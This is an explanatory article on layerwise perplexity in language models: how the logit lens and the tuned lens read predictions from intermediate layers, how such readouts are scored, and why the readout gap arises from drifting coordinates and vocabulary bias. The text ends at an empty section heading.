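# Layerwise Perplexity and the Gap Between Intermediate-Layer Readouts and Full-Model Performance

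## Reading a prediction from every layer

Layerwise perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text when its prediction is taken partway through the computation. A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next piece. It computes these probabilities in a series of steps called layers, and normally converts only the state after the last layer into a prediction. The same conversion can also run on the state after any earlier layer, because all these states have the same shape. Comparing each layer's prediction with the real text gives one score per layer, and in the early and middle layers that score is usually far worse than the full model's. The cause of this gap is harder to establish than its size.

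### From tokens to probabilities

The pieces of text, called tokens, are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2, the OpenAI model used in much of the early work on this subject, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) has a diagram of a model that, given the opening "So long and thanks for", assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and smaller values to other tokens.

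Nearly all such models are transformers. A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers, from an embedding matrix. In the largest GPT-2 the vector has 1,600 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in that model. Each layer has two parts. Attention forms a weighted sum of information from the current position and the positions before it, with weights that depend on how well the vectors match. A feedforward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. As Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out in the same textbook's chapter on transformers, attention is the only part that brings in information from other positions. The vector at position 10 can therefore draw only on tokens 1 to 10, and one pass over a text predicts the next token at every position without using that token.

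Neither part of a layer replaces the vector it receives; each adds something to it. For a whole layer:

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + F(h(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the vector at one position after ℓ layers, h(0) is the embedding, and F is everything the next layer computes, with different weights in each layer. F also depends, through attention, on the vectors at earlier positions, which the formula omits. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The stream does no processing itself, so whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it.

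Two operations remain after the last layer. The final normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned gain and offset. Some newer models use a variant that only rescales. The unembedding matrix then turns the normalised vector into one score, called a logit, per vocabulary token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

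Many models, including GPT-2, use the transpose of the embedding matrix as the unembedding matrix. The name "unembedding" is still slightly misleading, because it suggests the inverse of the embedding. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers, in which the unembedding acts directly on the embedding. The best such a model can do is learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack", and a matrix that does this is not the inverse of the embedding. Training fits the unembedding to predict the next token from the last layer's states.

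### The logit lens

A readout is any function that turns a layer's state into a distribution over next tokens. The simplest is the logit lens, which follows from the update rule in two lines. Write u(k) for what a layer adds to h(k), U for the unembedding, Norm for the final normalisation and L for the number of layers. Applying the rule repeatedly from layer ℓ to the end gives the full model's output as

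softmax( U · Norm( h(ℓ) + u(ℓ) + u(ℓ+1) + … + u(L−1) ) )

This is exact for every ℓ. The logit lens sets all the remaining updates to zero:

softmax( U · Norm( h(ℓ) ) )

The lens uses the model's own U and Norm, so it has no parameters to fit. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) derives the lens this way, then replaces it with a readout that first passes the state through a fitted map.

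The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the common description that the lens shows what the model would predict if computation stopped at that layer. This is arithmetically correct, but the model was not trained to stop there. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) more carefully describes the lens as measuring how close a state already is to one from which the answer can be read directly, without accounting for what further processing would do to that state.

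Descriptions of the lens differ in how they treat normalisation. The survey's formula omits it. *TriLens* (2026) follows the usual construction, applying the model's final normalisation at every depth rather than the one each layer applies to its own input. Because this brings every state to a common scale, an early state can produce logits as widely spread as a late one, and hence an equally sharp distribution, whether or not its prediction is right. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) adds a check that applies the normalisation once and confirms, on every prompt, that the readout at the last layer reproduces the model's real output. This catches scripts that normalise twice or take their states from the wrong place.

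The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist named the lens in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, which applied it to GPT-2. (A commenter later pointed to a paper on BERT, another language model, that had introduced essentially the same technique a few months earlier.) In the main example, nostalgebraist printed the top-ranked token at each position and layer for a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, later ones gave tokens of the right part of speech or register, and still later ones gave better candidates. After "an aut", the top token was "oreceptor" in the middle layers and the correct "oregressive" in later ones. After "model with 175", the top token was at first "million" and ended as a comma, where the real text had "billion".

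The top token shows only part of a layer's prediction, so the post also tracked how each layer ranked the full model's top token. By the middle of the network, that token usually ranked near the top. These comparisons measure agreement with the model's final output, not with the actual text, so a layer can agree closely with the final output on a token that both get wrong, as with the comma.

In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the distribution after a single layer already looked more like the final output than like the input. This was a surprise, because one might expect the states to change gradually from resembling the current token to resembling the next one, which is roughly how Jurafsky and Martin describe the residual stream. An addendum to the post softened this finding. The measure of distance was asymmetric, and the jump was much smaller when measured from the input's side. Some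 input tokens also kept a rank in the hundreds or low thousands through many layers, which is high in a vocabulary of fifty thousand.

Why should the lens work at all? A model could, in principle, rotate its vectors at every layer and compute exactly the same outputs, and the lens would then return gibberish. The post offers two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. Each layer adds to its input, so leaving things in the same coordinates is the easy course. And weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both are reasons to expect a tendency and neither is a guarantee. In May 2021 nostalgebraist announced a follow-up notebook that tried the lens on models from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Because the plain lens recovered little of use from the GPT-Neo family, the notebook added a variant that keeps the last layer:

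softmax( U · Norm( h(ℓ) + F_last(h(ℓ)) ) )

The variant skips the layers between depth ℓ and the last layer, then applies the last layer before the unembedding. It helped a good deal with some models, though Belrose and colleagues judge it only partly successful on GPT-Neo. It also changes what the score measures, since the readout includes the last layer's computation, which the state at depth ℓ has not yet undergone.

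### Scoring a readout

The basic score is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the readout gave to the actual next token, averaged over positions. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, so a cross-entropy of 2 nats is a perplexity of about 7.4. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 7.4 tokens, including the right one, would get the same score.

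Uniform guessing over the whole vocabulary gives a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size. For GPT-2 that is 50,257, which corresponds to a loss of 10.8 nats per token. A readout can do worse than this by being confidently wrong. If it puts nearly all the probability on a wrong token and only one part in a hundred million on the right one, its loss at that position is 18.4 nats. Even rare errors of this kind can greatly raise perplexity. If a readout gives the right token a probability of one half at nine positions out of ten and one in a billion at the tenth, its perplexity is about 15, compared with 2 if the tenth position is excluded. A layer can therefore score poorly because its readout is vague everywhere or because it is occasionally badly wrong, and the average score alone is not enough to tell which.

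Perplexity is measured per token, and models split text into tokens differently. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* therefore states that any comparison between models must take tokenisation into account. Bits per byte avoids this problem. It is the total loss over a text in nats, divided by 0.693 to convert it to bits, then by the number of bytes in the text. If a token averages four bytes, a loss of 2 nats per token is 0.72 bits per byte. Within one model, on one text, the conversion is a constant factor, so it doesn't change the shape of the loss curve.

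The KL divergence from the final distribution leaves the true token out and compares the readout with the full model. At one position, with p the full model's distribution and q the readout's, it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. This is the asymmetric measure from the 2020 post. On the plot that included the input layer, the largest values were well above 30. A uniform readout can never be more than 10.8 nats, or 15.6 bits, from any GPT-2 output, so the lens was in places much further from the final distribution than blind guessing would be.

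The readout gap is the loss of a readout at a given layer minus the loss of the full model on the same text. If the full model has a loss of 2 nats and the readout at layer 20 has a loss of 5, the gap is 3 nats, and the perplexity at layer 20 (about 148) is about 20 times the full model's. The gap is best stated in nats because differences in loss correspond to ratios of perplexity.

If the real next tokens were distributed exactly as the full model predicts, the expected gap would equal the average KL divergence. Real text doesn't follow that distribution exactly, so the two can differ. The gap can even be negative, which KL divergence cannot, because an intermediate readout may predict the text better than the full model does. Intermediate layers can also be more accurate. On puzzles that chain ten family relations, Curth and colleagues found up to 50% correct answers at intermediate layers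 of Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model, but 10% at the last layer, where the top token was often a blank to fill in. They attribute the difference partly to prompts that lacked the format used in the model's later training.

### The measurement, step by step

1. Choose a text, preferably one that the model did not train on, and cut it into chunks that fit the model's context window. Belrose and colleagues evaluate on 16.4 million tokens of validation data, in chunks of 2,048.
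2. Run the model once over each chunk and store the residual stream at every position after every layer, from h(0) to h(L). A single run is enough, since the readouts do not interfere with it.
3. Decode each stored vector with the chosen readout.
4. Take the negative log probability of the token that actually follows, and average over positions, separately for each layer.
5. Exponentiate the averages for layerwise perplexity, or subtract the last layer's loss for the readout gap, and plot the result against depth.

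For the largest GPT-2, the 49 stored vectors contain 78,400 numbers for each token, and decoding them produces about 2.5 million logits for each token. It therefore makes sense to process the text in chunks and keep only a running total of the loss for each layer.

The chunks also have to be the same for every layer and for the full model, because tokens near the start of a chunk have little context before them and are harder to predict. In Hugging Face's worked example, GPT-2 Large has a perplexity of 19.44 on a standard Wikipedia test set cut into separate chunks of 1,024 tokens, and 16.44 when the chunks overlap by half. The model is the same in both cases, but anyone who mixed the two set-ups would count the difference of 0.17 nats as part of the gap between a layer and the full model.

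A poor readout from an intermediate layer is hard to interpret. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, the phrase "when people say plasma" appears twice in a text. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens showed the word only in the very last layers. The poor readout at a much earlier layer could have several explanations. The word may still be only at its earlier position in the text because no attention layer has yet carried it over. It may also have arrived in a form that the unembedding does not pick up. According to the documentation of the *Tuned Lens* software, representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched from layer to layer, and *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that information on which later layers depend may never appear as a top-ranked token. Or the position may hold relevant information, such as the fact that a phrase is repeating, which the model has not yet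 turned into "plasma".

A layer can score badly because the answer is absent, stored in another form, or not yet computed. All three produce the same high loss, so the loss alone doesn't show which one applies. For this reason, *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, reads only the last ten layers through the lens and treats the result as a sign of what is decodable, not as direct causal evidence.

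## How layerwise perplexity changes with depth and model size

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues plotted perplexity against layer index for EleutherAI's Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, and for GPT-NeoX-20B. They used both the logit lens and the tuned lens, which first passes each state through a map fitted for its layer. The models share an architecture, a training set and a codebase, so differences between their curves should come mainly from size.

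The tuned lens gave lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout. Its predictions tended to improve with each layer and converge smoothly on the final output. The logit-lens curves varied more between independently trained models, which suggests that their shape depends partly on the coordinates each model learned in training and partly on how much information about the next token each layer holds.

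Training scores only the last layer's prediction, so nothing directly requires each earlier layer to lower the perplexity of the prediction the unembedding would give at that point. But training indirectly favours updates that reduce the loss at their own depth, because the final loss is, to a first approximation, the loss at an intermediate state plus the effect of each later update along the gradient of the loss. Belrose and colleagues compared updates with gradients in Pythia 6.9B. At every layer, the cosine between the two was negative at least 95% of the time, meaning the update pointed towards lower loss. The cosine never exceeded 0.05 in size, so at most 0.25% of an update's squared length lay along the gradient. To first order, only this small component changes the loss at that depth, and it usually reduces it.

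The same work includes curves for GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT (a Meta family) and BLOOM (a multilingual family), but these are harder to compare with one another because the readouts differ. Belrose and colleagues kept the model's last layer in the readout for GPT-Neo, which adds a layer of computation, and left it out for GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B. Even so, on a passage from the abstract of the original transformer paper, the logit lens produced no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo 2.7B before layer 21 of 32. They plotted only BLOOM 560M both ways, and the tuned lens performed better than the logit lens in both versions.

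The evaluation text also differs between model families. Belrose and colleagues used validation data from each model's own training set where they could get it, and the Pile, EleutherAI's dataset, for GPT-2 and BLOOM. One family's curve may therefore be lower only because its text is easier or its tokeniser is different.

### Recurrent models and newer transformers

Layerwise readouts need a residual stream but not attention, so they can also be applied to recurrent networks such as Mamba and RWKV. These networks carry information forward through the text in a fixed-size state instead of looking back at every earlier position, but they still add each layer's output to a running sum. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) fitted tuned lenses to three sizes of Mamba and a 3-billion-parameter RWKV, all trained on the Pile, and scored the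 lenses on Pile text. As in transformers, tuned-lens perplexity fell with every layer and stayed below that of the logit lens.

Under the logit lens, Mamba and RWKV had similar perplexities in later layers, but Mamba's were much higher in early ones. Mamba also did worse than RWKV and Pythia under the tuned lens at every size, when compared at the same fraction of depth. Paulo and colleagues suggest that this is because Mamba uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so its early layers decode to the input token. A model can have much worse early readouts than another of similar size and still reach comparable perplexity, which is a reason not to judge a model's quality by the early part of its curve.

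For more recent transformers, researchers have mostly measured something close to layerwise perplexity for another purpose. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) treats each layer's logit-lens output in 50 models as a separate model, and finds a median distance of 3.0 bits per byte between neighbouring layers. The median distance between whole models was 0.40 for a model and its fine-tuned version, 0.95 for random models of the same type, and 2.2 for models of different types. Measured with the logit lens, adding one layer therefore typically changes the prediction more than switching to a model of a different type does.

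That is hard to believe as a description of what a layer computes, partly because the results vary so much. Their standard deviation was 13 bits per byte, while uniform guessing over GPT-2's vocabulary would give a loss of only about 3.9, assuming four bytes per token. A spread that wide suggests that some readouts are confidently wrong. However, models of the same type had similar profiles from layer to layer, so the errors are at least systematic.

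*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) provides the closest thing to a full curve for a large recent model. It applied the logit lens to every layer of Llama 3.1 70B and measured each layer's KL divergence from the model's final prediction, as well as how many of the top five tokens the layer's prediction shared with the final one. Around the middle of the network, the divergence began to drop and the overlap rose sharply. Neither measure is a perplexity, and the text was ten grade-school math problems, a small and unusual sample.

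Two papers from 2026 cover more models. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* computes logit-lens surprisal, which is the loss before averaging, at every layer of twelve base models. The models have 4 to 72 billion parameters and come from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 families. The paper sums the surprisals of each word's tokens, which gives a per-word score that, like bits per byte, can be compared across families.

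*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) applies the tuned lens to Qwen 3.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 models on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes with known probabilities. On ordinary text, part of every layer's loss is unpredictability that no model could remove, and nobody can say exactly how much because the true distribution of the next token is unknown. With a known process, the KL divergence from the true distribution can be computed, and it would be zero for a perfect readout. However, the sequences are artificial, so a layer's score on them may not carry over to English.

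### Lining up models of different depth

How models of different sizes compare depends on which layers are matched. Suppose a 12-layer model and a 48-layer model both start with a readout loss of 9 nats, and the loss falls linearly with depth to 3.0 nats in the small model and 2.4 in the large one. Real curves are less regular.

| Measure | 12-layer model | 48-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at layer 6 | 6.0 nats | 8.2 nats |
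| Loss at half depth | 6.0 nats | 5.7 nats |
| Improvement per layer | 0.50 nats | 0.14 nats |
| Total improvement | 6.0 nats | 6.6 nats |
| Readout gap at half depth | 3.0 nats | 3.3 nats |

At layer 6, the small model's readout has a much lower loss because the small model has run half its layers and the large model only an eighth. At half depth, the large model's loss is slightly lower, but its readout gap is wider because the gap is measured from a lower final loss. Gap and loss can therefore rank the two models differently at the same relative depth, even when both are measured correctly.

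Parameter count is a poor guide to depth. Pythia 410M has 24 layers, while Pythia 1B has 16. Pythia 2.8B and Pythia 6.9B both have 32, so they can be compared at any layer index, and they differ mostly in width. Layers themselves differ between architectures. A Mamba layer has no separate feedforward network, and Mamba 2.8B has 64 layers where Pythia 2.8B has 32. Paulo and colleagues plot their curves against relative depth, which avoids the mismatch in layer counts but assumes that the halfway points of two models correspond, and that assumption needs testing.

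### The equi-learning law

*A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (He and Su, 2024) reports that every layer, from the lowest to the highest, improves prediction by about the same factor. He and Su report this for transformers, Mamba and RWKV, and call it the law of equi-learning.

Their measure is not perplexity. Each token has a number, its index in the vocabulary. At each layer, He and Su fit a linear regression that predicts the next token's index x from the state h:

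x̂ = w · h + b

The prediction residual, PR, is the share of the variation in x that the regression leaves unexplained:

PR = Σ (x − x̂)² / Σ (x − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average index. A value of 1 means that the state is no help, and 0 means that it gives the index exactly. The law states that

PR(ℓ) ≈ ρ^(ℓ−1) · PR(1)

with a constant ρ slightly below 1. On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line, and the correlation between log PR and layer index was between −0.983 and −0.997 in the models that He and Su tested.

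For GPT-1, the 12-layer predecessor of GPT-2, ρ is about 0.993, so each layer removes about 0.7% of the residual it receives. After the eleven steps from layer 1 to layer 12, about 93% of the first layer's residual remains (0.993¹¹ ≈ 0.926). Since PR can't exceed 1, those eleven layers together explain at most another 7.4% of the variation in the index. A straight line on a logarithmic plot can look like a large improvement when the axis covers a narrow range.

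He and Su also compared model sizes within the GPT-2, RWKV and Mamba series. Larger models tended to have lower residuals at both the first and last layers. They also had a higher ρ, meaning that each layer reduced the residual by a smaller proportion, but the total reduction was proportionally larger because they have more layers. For example, with invented values, a 12-layer model with a ρ of 0.990 ends with 90% of its first-layer residual, while a 48-layer model with a ρ of 0.995 ends with 79%.

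The pattern emerges during training. In an untrained Pythia 1B, the residual could rise with depth, and the law became clear only after about 8,000 of 143,000 training steps. It did not appear for next-token prediction in BERT, RoBERTa or T5, which were trained to fill in missing text. When He and Su used the regression to recover the current token instead of the next one, the residual rose with depth. The stream therefore becomes less informative about the current token as it becomes more informative about the next one, at least as measured by a linear regression on the token index.

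We can learn little about perplexity directly from a regression on vocabulary indices, because perplexity and index error can rank the same two situations in opposite orders. If the next token is equally likely to be number 10 or number 40,000, a model that assigns these probabilities has a perplexity of 2, but the best single guess at the index is 20,005, which is always off by almost 20,000. If the next token is instead equally likely to be any of the 101 tokens numbered 1,000 to 1,100, perplexity rises to 101, but the typical error in the index is only about 29.

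The index does carry some information, because common tokenisers build their vocabulary by repeatedly merging frequent pairs of characters or fragments, so low numbers tend to go to common pieces. A state that indicates whether a common or a rare token comes next would therefore reduce PR without identifying the token. He and Su's supplement supports this. When they shuffled the vocabulary, PR still tended to fall with depth, but the law was no longer very clear. The even steps thus depend on the order in which a tokeniser numbers its tokens, whereas perplexity would be the same under any numbering.

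The choice of text is another reason for caution about the straightness of the line. He and Su tried eight text collections and, unless they state otherwise, used for each model the one that gave the strongest correlation. With the RedPajama collection, the residual still fell across the layers of the four models they show, but it followed no clear law. Comparisons between model sizes also call for caution, because the regression is scored on the data it was fitted to and a wider model gives it more inputs. For Llama 2 13B, the sample was 100 passages of at most 512 tokens each, or about 51,000 positions, and each state has 5,120 entries. A regression of that size would explain about a tenth of the variation in pure noise. This effect cannot produce a decline across the layers of one model, where the width is constant, but it could make larger models look better at every layer.

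In one respect, the regression is a fairer test of early layers than the logit lens, because it is fitted separately at each layer and so isn't affected by a change of coordinates between layers. The general decline is therefore reasonable evidence that information about the next token becomes easier to extract throughout the network. He and Su go further and conclude that a model has acquired half its predictive capability by the middle layer. This holds if capability is measured by the logarithm of PR, but in Llama 3.1 70B the logit lens only begins to agree with the final output around the middle layer.

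### Do deeper models compute anything new?

Among 132 openly available base models, Csordás and colleagues found that deeper models generally perform better, even after controlling for other aspects of scale. The extra layers might carry out computations that a shallower model has too few layers for, or they might divide the same computation into smaller steps. In the second case, layers at the same relative depth in different models should correspond, so relative depth would be the right axis for comparing perplexity curves.

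Csordás and colleagues tested whether a larger model does something new in its additional layers. They compared two Qwen 2.5 models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers and the other with 14 billion parameters and 48 layers. For every pair of layers, they fitted a linear map from the small model's state to the large model's state and measured the error as a fraction of the large state's length. If the additional layers did something new, no layer of the small model should predict the states there well. Instead, the best matches lay along a diagonal, pairing layers at the same relative depth in each model, such as the halfway points.

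This supports the use of relative depth, though the evidence comes from one pair of models from one family. The error measure also averages over the whole vector, so a new computation would hardly affect it if the result took up a small part of the stream. The gradients in Pythia suggest that a small part of an update can be the part that matters for the loss.

In their other experiments, on Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed them a lot. Skipping one in the second half had only weak effects on later layers, but harmed the model's output about as much. When they skipped a layer only at earlier positions in the text and measured the effect at later positions, skipping second-half layers made almost no difference, except for some at the very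 top. They interpret this to mean that the first half gathers and combines information, and the second half adjusts the probabilities of the current token in steps that hardly depend on one another.

A model that builds complex answers out of simpler ones should use more layers on harder problems. Csordás and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems of graded difficulty and on questions that chain several facts, with 20 examples at each level, and found that the average depth of the layers that mattered did not change with difficulty. Small models that they trained from scratch on mathematics did use more layers on harder problems, so transformers do not seem bound to a fixed depth of processing. The fixed depth may come from what large models learn in general pretraining.

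The results are hard to reconcile with equal progress at every layer. If Llama's early layers mostly build up information that later layers use, they have a large effect on the final loss even though their own readouts can be poor. He and Su's regression would detect some of that information as it accumulates, but the logit lens would detect it only once the model had put it into a form the unembedding can read. The two methods can therefore produce curves with different shapes that are both accurate.

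### Loss against total depth

A separate line of work asks how the finished model's loss depends on the number of layers it has. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, fitted the formula

L = a / m^α + b / n^β + c / D^γ + L₀

where m is the width of the residual stream, n the number of layers, D the amount of training data and L₀ the loss that no model could avoid. The data were 203 results from the Chinchilla project, a set of training runs at many sizes by DeepMind. The exponent for depth came out at 1.2 ± 0.3, close to simple inverse proportion. Doubling the number of layers would then roughly halve the part of the loss that is due to limited depth, and leave the other terms alone.

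The formula fits closely, with an average error of 0.4%, and fits held-out data about as well. However, Liu and colleagues proposed the formula instead of deriving it, and they left out the 40 results with the highest loss because those did not follow the same trend. Depth also grows together with width in the Chinchilla models, which limits how well the data can separate the two effects.

Liu and colleagues base their explanation on the models' internal states. In Pythia 410M, the first and last layers turn the state through nearly 90 degrees, while the layers between them turn it by similar small angles for 99.6% of tokens. Most of the exceptions they checked were the first tokens of documents. In deeper Pythia models, the middle layers turn the state less, by an average angle roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. This is consistent with the diagonal in the Qwen maps,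 but the similarity of the angles is harder to reconcile with Llama 3.1 70B, where Csordás and colleagues saw contributions shrink sharply around the middle.

Liu and colleagues argue that the middle layers act like a group of estimators whose errors partly cancel. Suppose that each of n layers tries to supply the whole transformation, and adds 1/n of its attempt to the stream. Each attempt has an error of typical size e, so each layer contributes an error of e/n. If the errors are independent, the total grows with the square root of the number of layers:

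√n · (e/n) = e/√n

Near the best possible state, the loss rises with the square of the error, so the excess loss is proportional to e²/n.

The main alternative explanation is that the layers follow a smooth path, and adding layers divides it into finer steps. For a fully trained model, this predicts an exponent of about 3. Liu and colleagues reproduced both cases by training toy networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer network. The exponent approached 3 by the end of training when the 128-layer network used the same weights in every layer, but stayed near 1 when each layer had independent weights. Incomplete training could also lower the exponent to 1 in the smooth case, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other mechanisms.

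The formula compares finished models, each with an unembedding fitted to its own last layer, so it does not imply that readout loss within one model falls in inverse proportion to the layer index. Layer 24 of a 48-layer model differs from the last layer of a 24-layer model because it was trained with 24 more layers after it to complete the computation. If each layer's step is half as long in the deeper model, its state at layer 24 has also covered only about half the distance.

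The averaging picture itself gives two different curves. At relative depth s, the stream has received a fraction s of the transformation and still lacks 1 − s. The layers so far have also added some error, which grows in proportion to s. For constants A and B, the excess loss of a readout would be roughly

A · (1 − s)² + B · s / n

At the last layer, s is 1 and the first term vanishes, leaving B/n, the inverse-depth result. At all other layers of a deep model, the first term dominates, and it depends only on relative depth. Halfway through, it is a quarter of its starting value, whether the model has 24 layers or 48. This is only a sketch. It ignores the large turns at both ends and the final normalisation, and it assumes that states are already close to their final state, which is not true of early ones. But it explains how two models could have nearly the same curve against relative depth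 while the deeper one has a lower final loss.

The script that Liu and colleagues describe also computes cross-entropy at each depth, on 4,800 web documents. It passes every intermediate state through the model's last layer and then applies the unembedding, as Belrose and colleagues did for GPT-Neo. In a model whose last layer rotates the state by almost 90 degrees, including that layer could considerably change how cross-entropy varies with depth.

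## Why the unembedding misreads early and middle layers

Training fits the unembedding only to last-layer states, so the logit lens can score an earlier state badly even when that state holds the same information as the last layer in a different arrangement.

Give A the output vector (4, 0) and B the output vector (0, 4), and leave out normalisation, so that a token's logit is the dot product of its vector with the state. After the last layer, the state is (1, 0) when the next token is A and (0, 1) when it is B. Now suppose that an earlier layer stores the two answers the other way round, with (0, 1) for A. The logits are then 0 for A and 4 for B, and the logit lens gives A a probability of

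1 / (1 + e⁴) ≈ 0.018

The perplexity is therefore 55.6, whereas random guessing would give 2. If we swap the two axes before applying the unembedding, the perplexity drops to 1.02. The state already determined the next token completely, and the swap added no information, so the whole 4-nat difference in loss came from the readout.

Smaller rotations raise perplexity less. If the layer had rotated A's state by 30 degrees from (1, 0), the perplexity would be 1.23. At 45 degrees it would be 2, the same as guessing, and at 60 degrees it would be 5.3.

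According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the logit lens assumes that a concept at an intermediate layer already lies along the direction it will have at the output. The paper treats the logit lens as a special case of the Jacobian lens, which multiplies the layer's state by the average derivative of the final state with respect to that state before applying the unembedding. The logit lens replaces that derivative with the identity matrix, but in the two-token example the correct matrix is the one that swaps the two tokens' directions.

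### The average update

Each update that the logit lens leaves out is the sum of its average over all positions in a large text and a remainder that depends on the context. Leaving out the update treats both parts as zero, which is reasonable for the remainder, since it averages to zero, but inaccurate for the average if it is large. Belrose and colleagues point out that a network can learn to rely on the sum of the average updates as a constant term.

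Suppose the later layers in the two-token model add (0, −2) at every position, whatever the text. The final states are (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, so the earlier states must be (1, 2) and (0, 3). The logit lens gives B the higher logit in both cases, by 4 and 12 respectively. If A and B are equally common, the lens's perplexity is 7.5. Adding (0, −2) to the earlier states before the unembedding brings it back to 1.02.

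An error like this favours the same tokens everywhere. To measure it, Belrose and colleagues average the probability that each token receives over all positions, once for the readout and once for the full model, and take the KL divergence between the two averages:

bias(ℓ) = Σ p̄(v) · log( p̄(v) / q̄(v) )

Here p̄(v) is the full model's average probability for token v, and q̄(v) is the readout's. In the example with the missing constant, the bias is 2.4 bits. Belrose and colleagues found in 2023 that the logit lens had a bias of about 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, even when the readout included the model's last layer. By comparison, the final output of Pythia 160M had a bias of 0.0068 bits relative to that of Pythia 12B, which is about 75 times its size.

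Averaging two sets of distributions cannot increase the average KL divergence between them, so the bias is a lower bound on the average divergence at individual positions. If the text were sampled from the full model's predictions, a bias of 4 to 5 bits would make the readout's perplexity at least 16 to 32 times the full model's.

A readout with a small bias can still be wrong. If A and B are equally common in the first example, where the layer swapped its axes, the logit lens gives each an average probability of one half. Its vocabulary bias is then zero, but its perplexity is 55.6.

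Vocabulary bias also undermines a common description of these curves, in which each layer revises the model's belief about the next token. Belrose and colleagues object that a rational forecaster's revisions should not go in a predictable direction. Anyone who knew which tokens the logit lens undervalues at some layer could predict that the probabilities of those tokens will rise, on average, in later layers.

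Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, compared each token's average probability at four intermediate layers of Pythia 6.9B with its average at the last layer. In early layers, the logit lens gave frequent tokens far too little probability, and the shortfall shrank with depth. The ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of English Wikipedia. If a readout gave them a hundredth of their proper probability, that alone would add 1.15 nats to the average loss and roughly triple the perplexity.

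Gupta and colleagues also found that the top-ranked token in early layers usually came from outside the thousand most frequent. They suggest that this reflects the size of that group, which contains tens of thousands of tokens, rather than a preference for rare words. A random pick from a vocabulary of 50,000 would land there 98% of the time. With the tuned lens, by contrast, more than 75% of the top tokens after the first layer of Pythia 6.9B were among the ten most frequent. Claims about what early layers predict can thus depend entirely on the readout.

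### Directions that drift

No constant can repair the swapped axes, because a constant moves every state by the same amount. To look for changes of coordinates, Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of different layers. A layer's covariance matrix records how much each entry of the state varies across positions, and how each pair of entries varies together. For two layers with matrices C and C′, their similarity score is

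⟨C, C′⟩ / ( ‖C‖ · ‖C′‖ )

The numerator multiplies matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the products. The denominator normalizes by the overall size of each matrix, so the score doesn't change merely because states grow longer with depth.

In Pythia 12B, two dimensions with very large variance, which first appear at layer 4, dominated the comparison between layers. With those removed, similarity between layers fell smoothly with distance. The covariance also often changed sharply at the final layer, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that the last layer of Pythia 410M rotates the state by nearly 90 degrees. The logit lens decodes every earlier state as if it had already been rotated.

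Covariance is only indirect evidence. If two layers store equally common tokens A and B on swapped axes, their covariances are the same, so the score would be 1 even though the logit lens failed. The score can also fall because a layer has added new information, even if the old information hasn't moved.

Transfer penalties test the point more directly, by taking a readout that works at one layer and applying it to another. Belrose and colleagues used the affine maps of the tuned lens for this. With a map fitted at layer ℓ and tested on states from layer ℓ′, the penalty is

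penalty(ℓ → ℓ′) = loss of map ℓ on states from ℓ′ − loss of map ℓ on states from ℓ

In Pythia 12B the penalties were low overall, and lowest between neighbouring layers. The rank correlation between penalty and covariance similarity was −0.78, so maps tended to transfer better between layers with similar covariance. Drift would produce this correlation, but distance between layers could also explain it. Similarity falls and penalties rise as layers get further apart, so the two would correlate even if neither caused the other.

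The penalty also combines differences in coordinates with differences in information. Suppose layer 20's map has a loss of 4 nats on its own layer's states and 5.5 on layer 10's, while layer 10's own map has a loss of 5 on layer 10's states. The penalty is 1.5 nats, but 1 nat of that arises because layer 10's states are harder to predict from even with the right map. Only the remaining 0.5 nats comes from using the wrong map.

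Neighbouring layers seem to share most of their coordinates. When Belrose and colleagues removed single layers from Pythia 6.9B, perplexity barely changed except when they removed the first layer, which did serious damage. Each layer must therefore be able to use a state that has skipped the layer before it. Small rotations between layers can still add up. Ten turns of 6 degrees in the same direction make 60 degrees, which is enough to score worse than guessing in the two-token example.

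### A few very large dimensions

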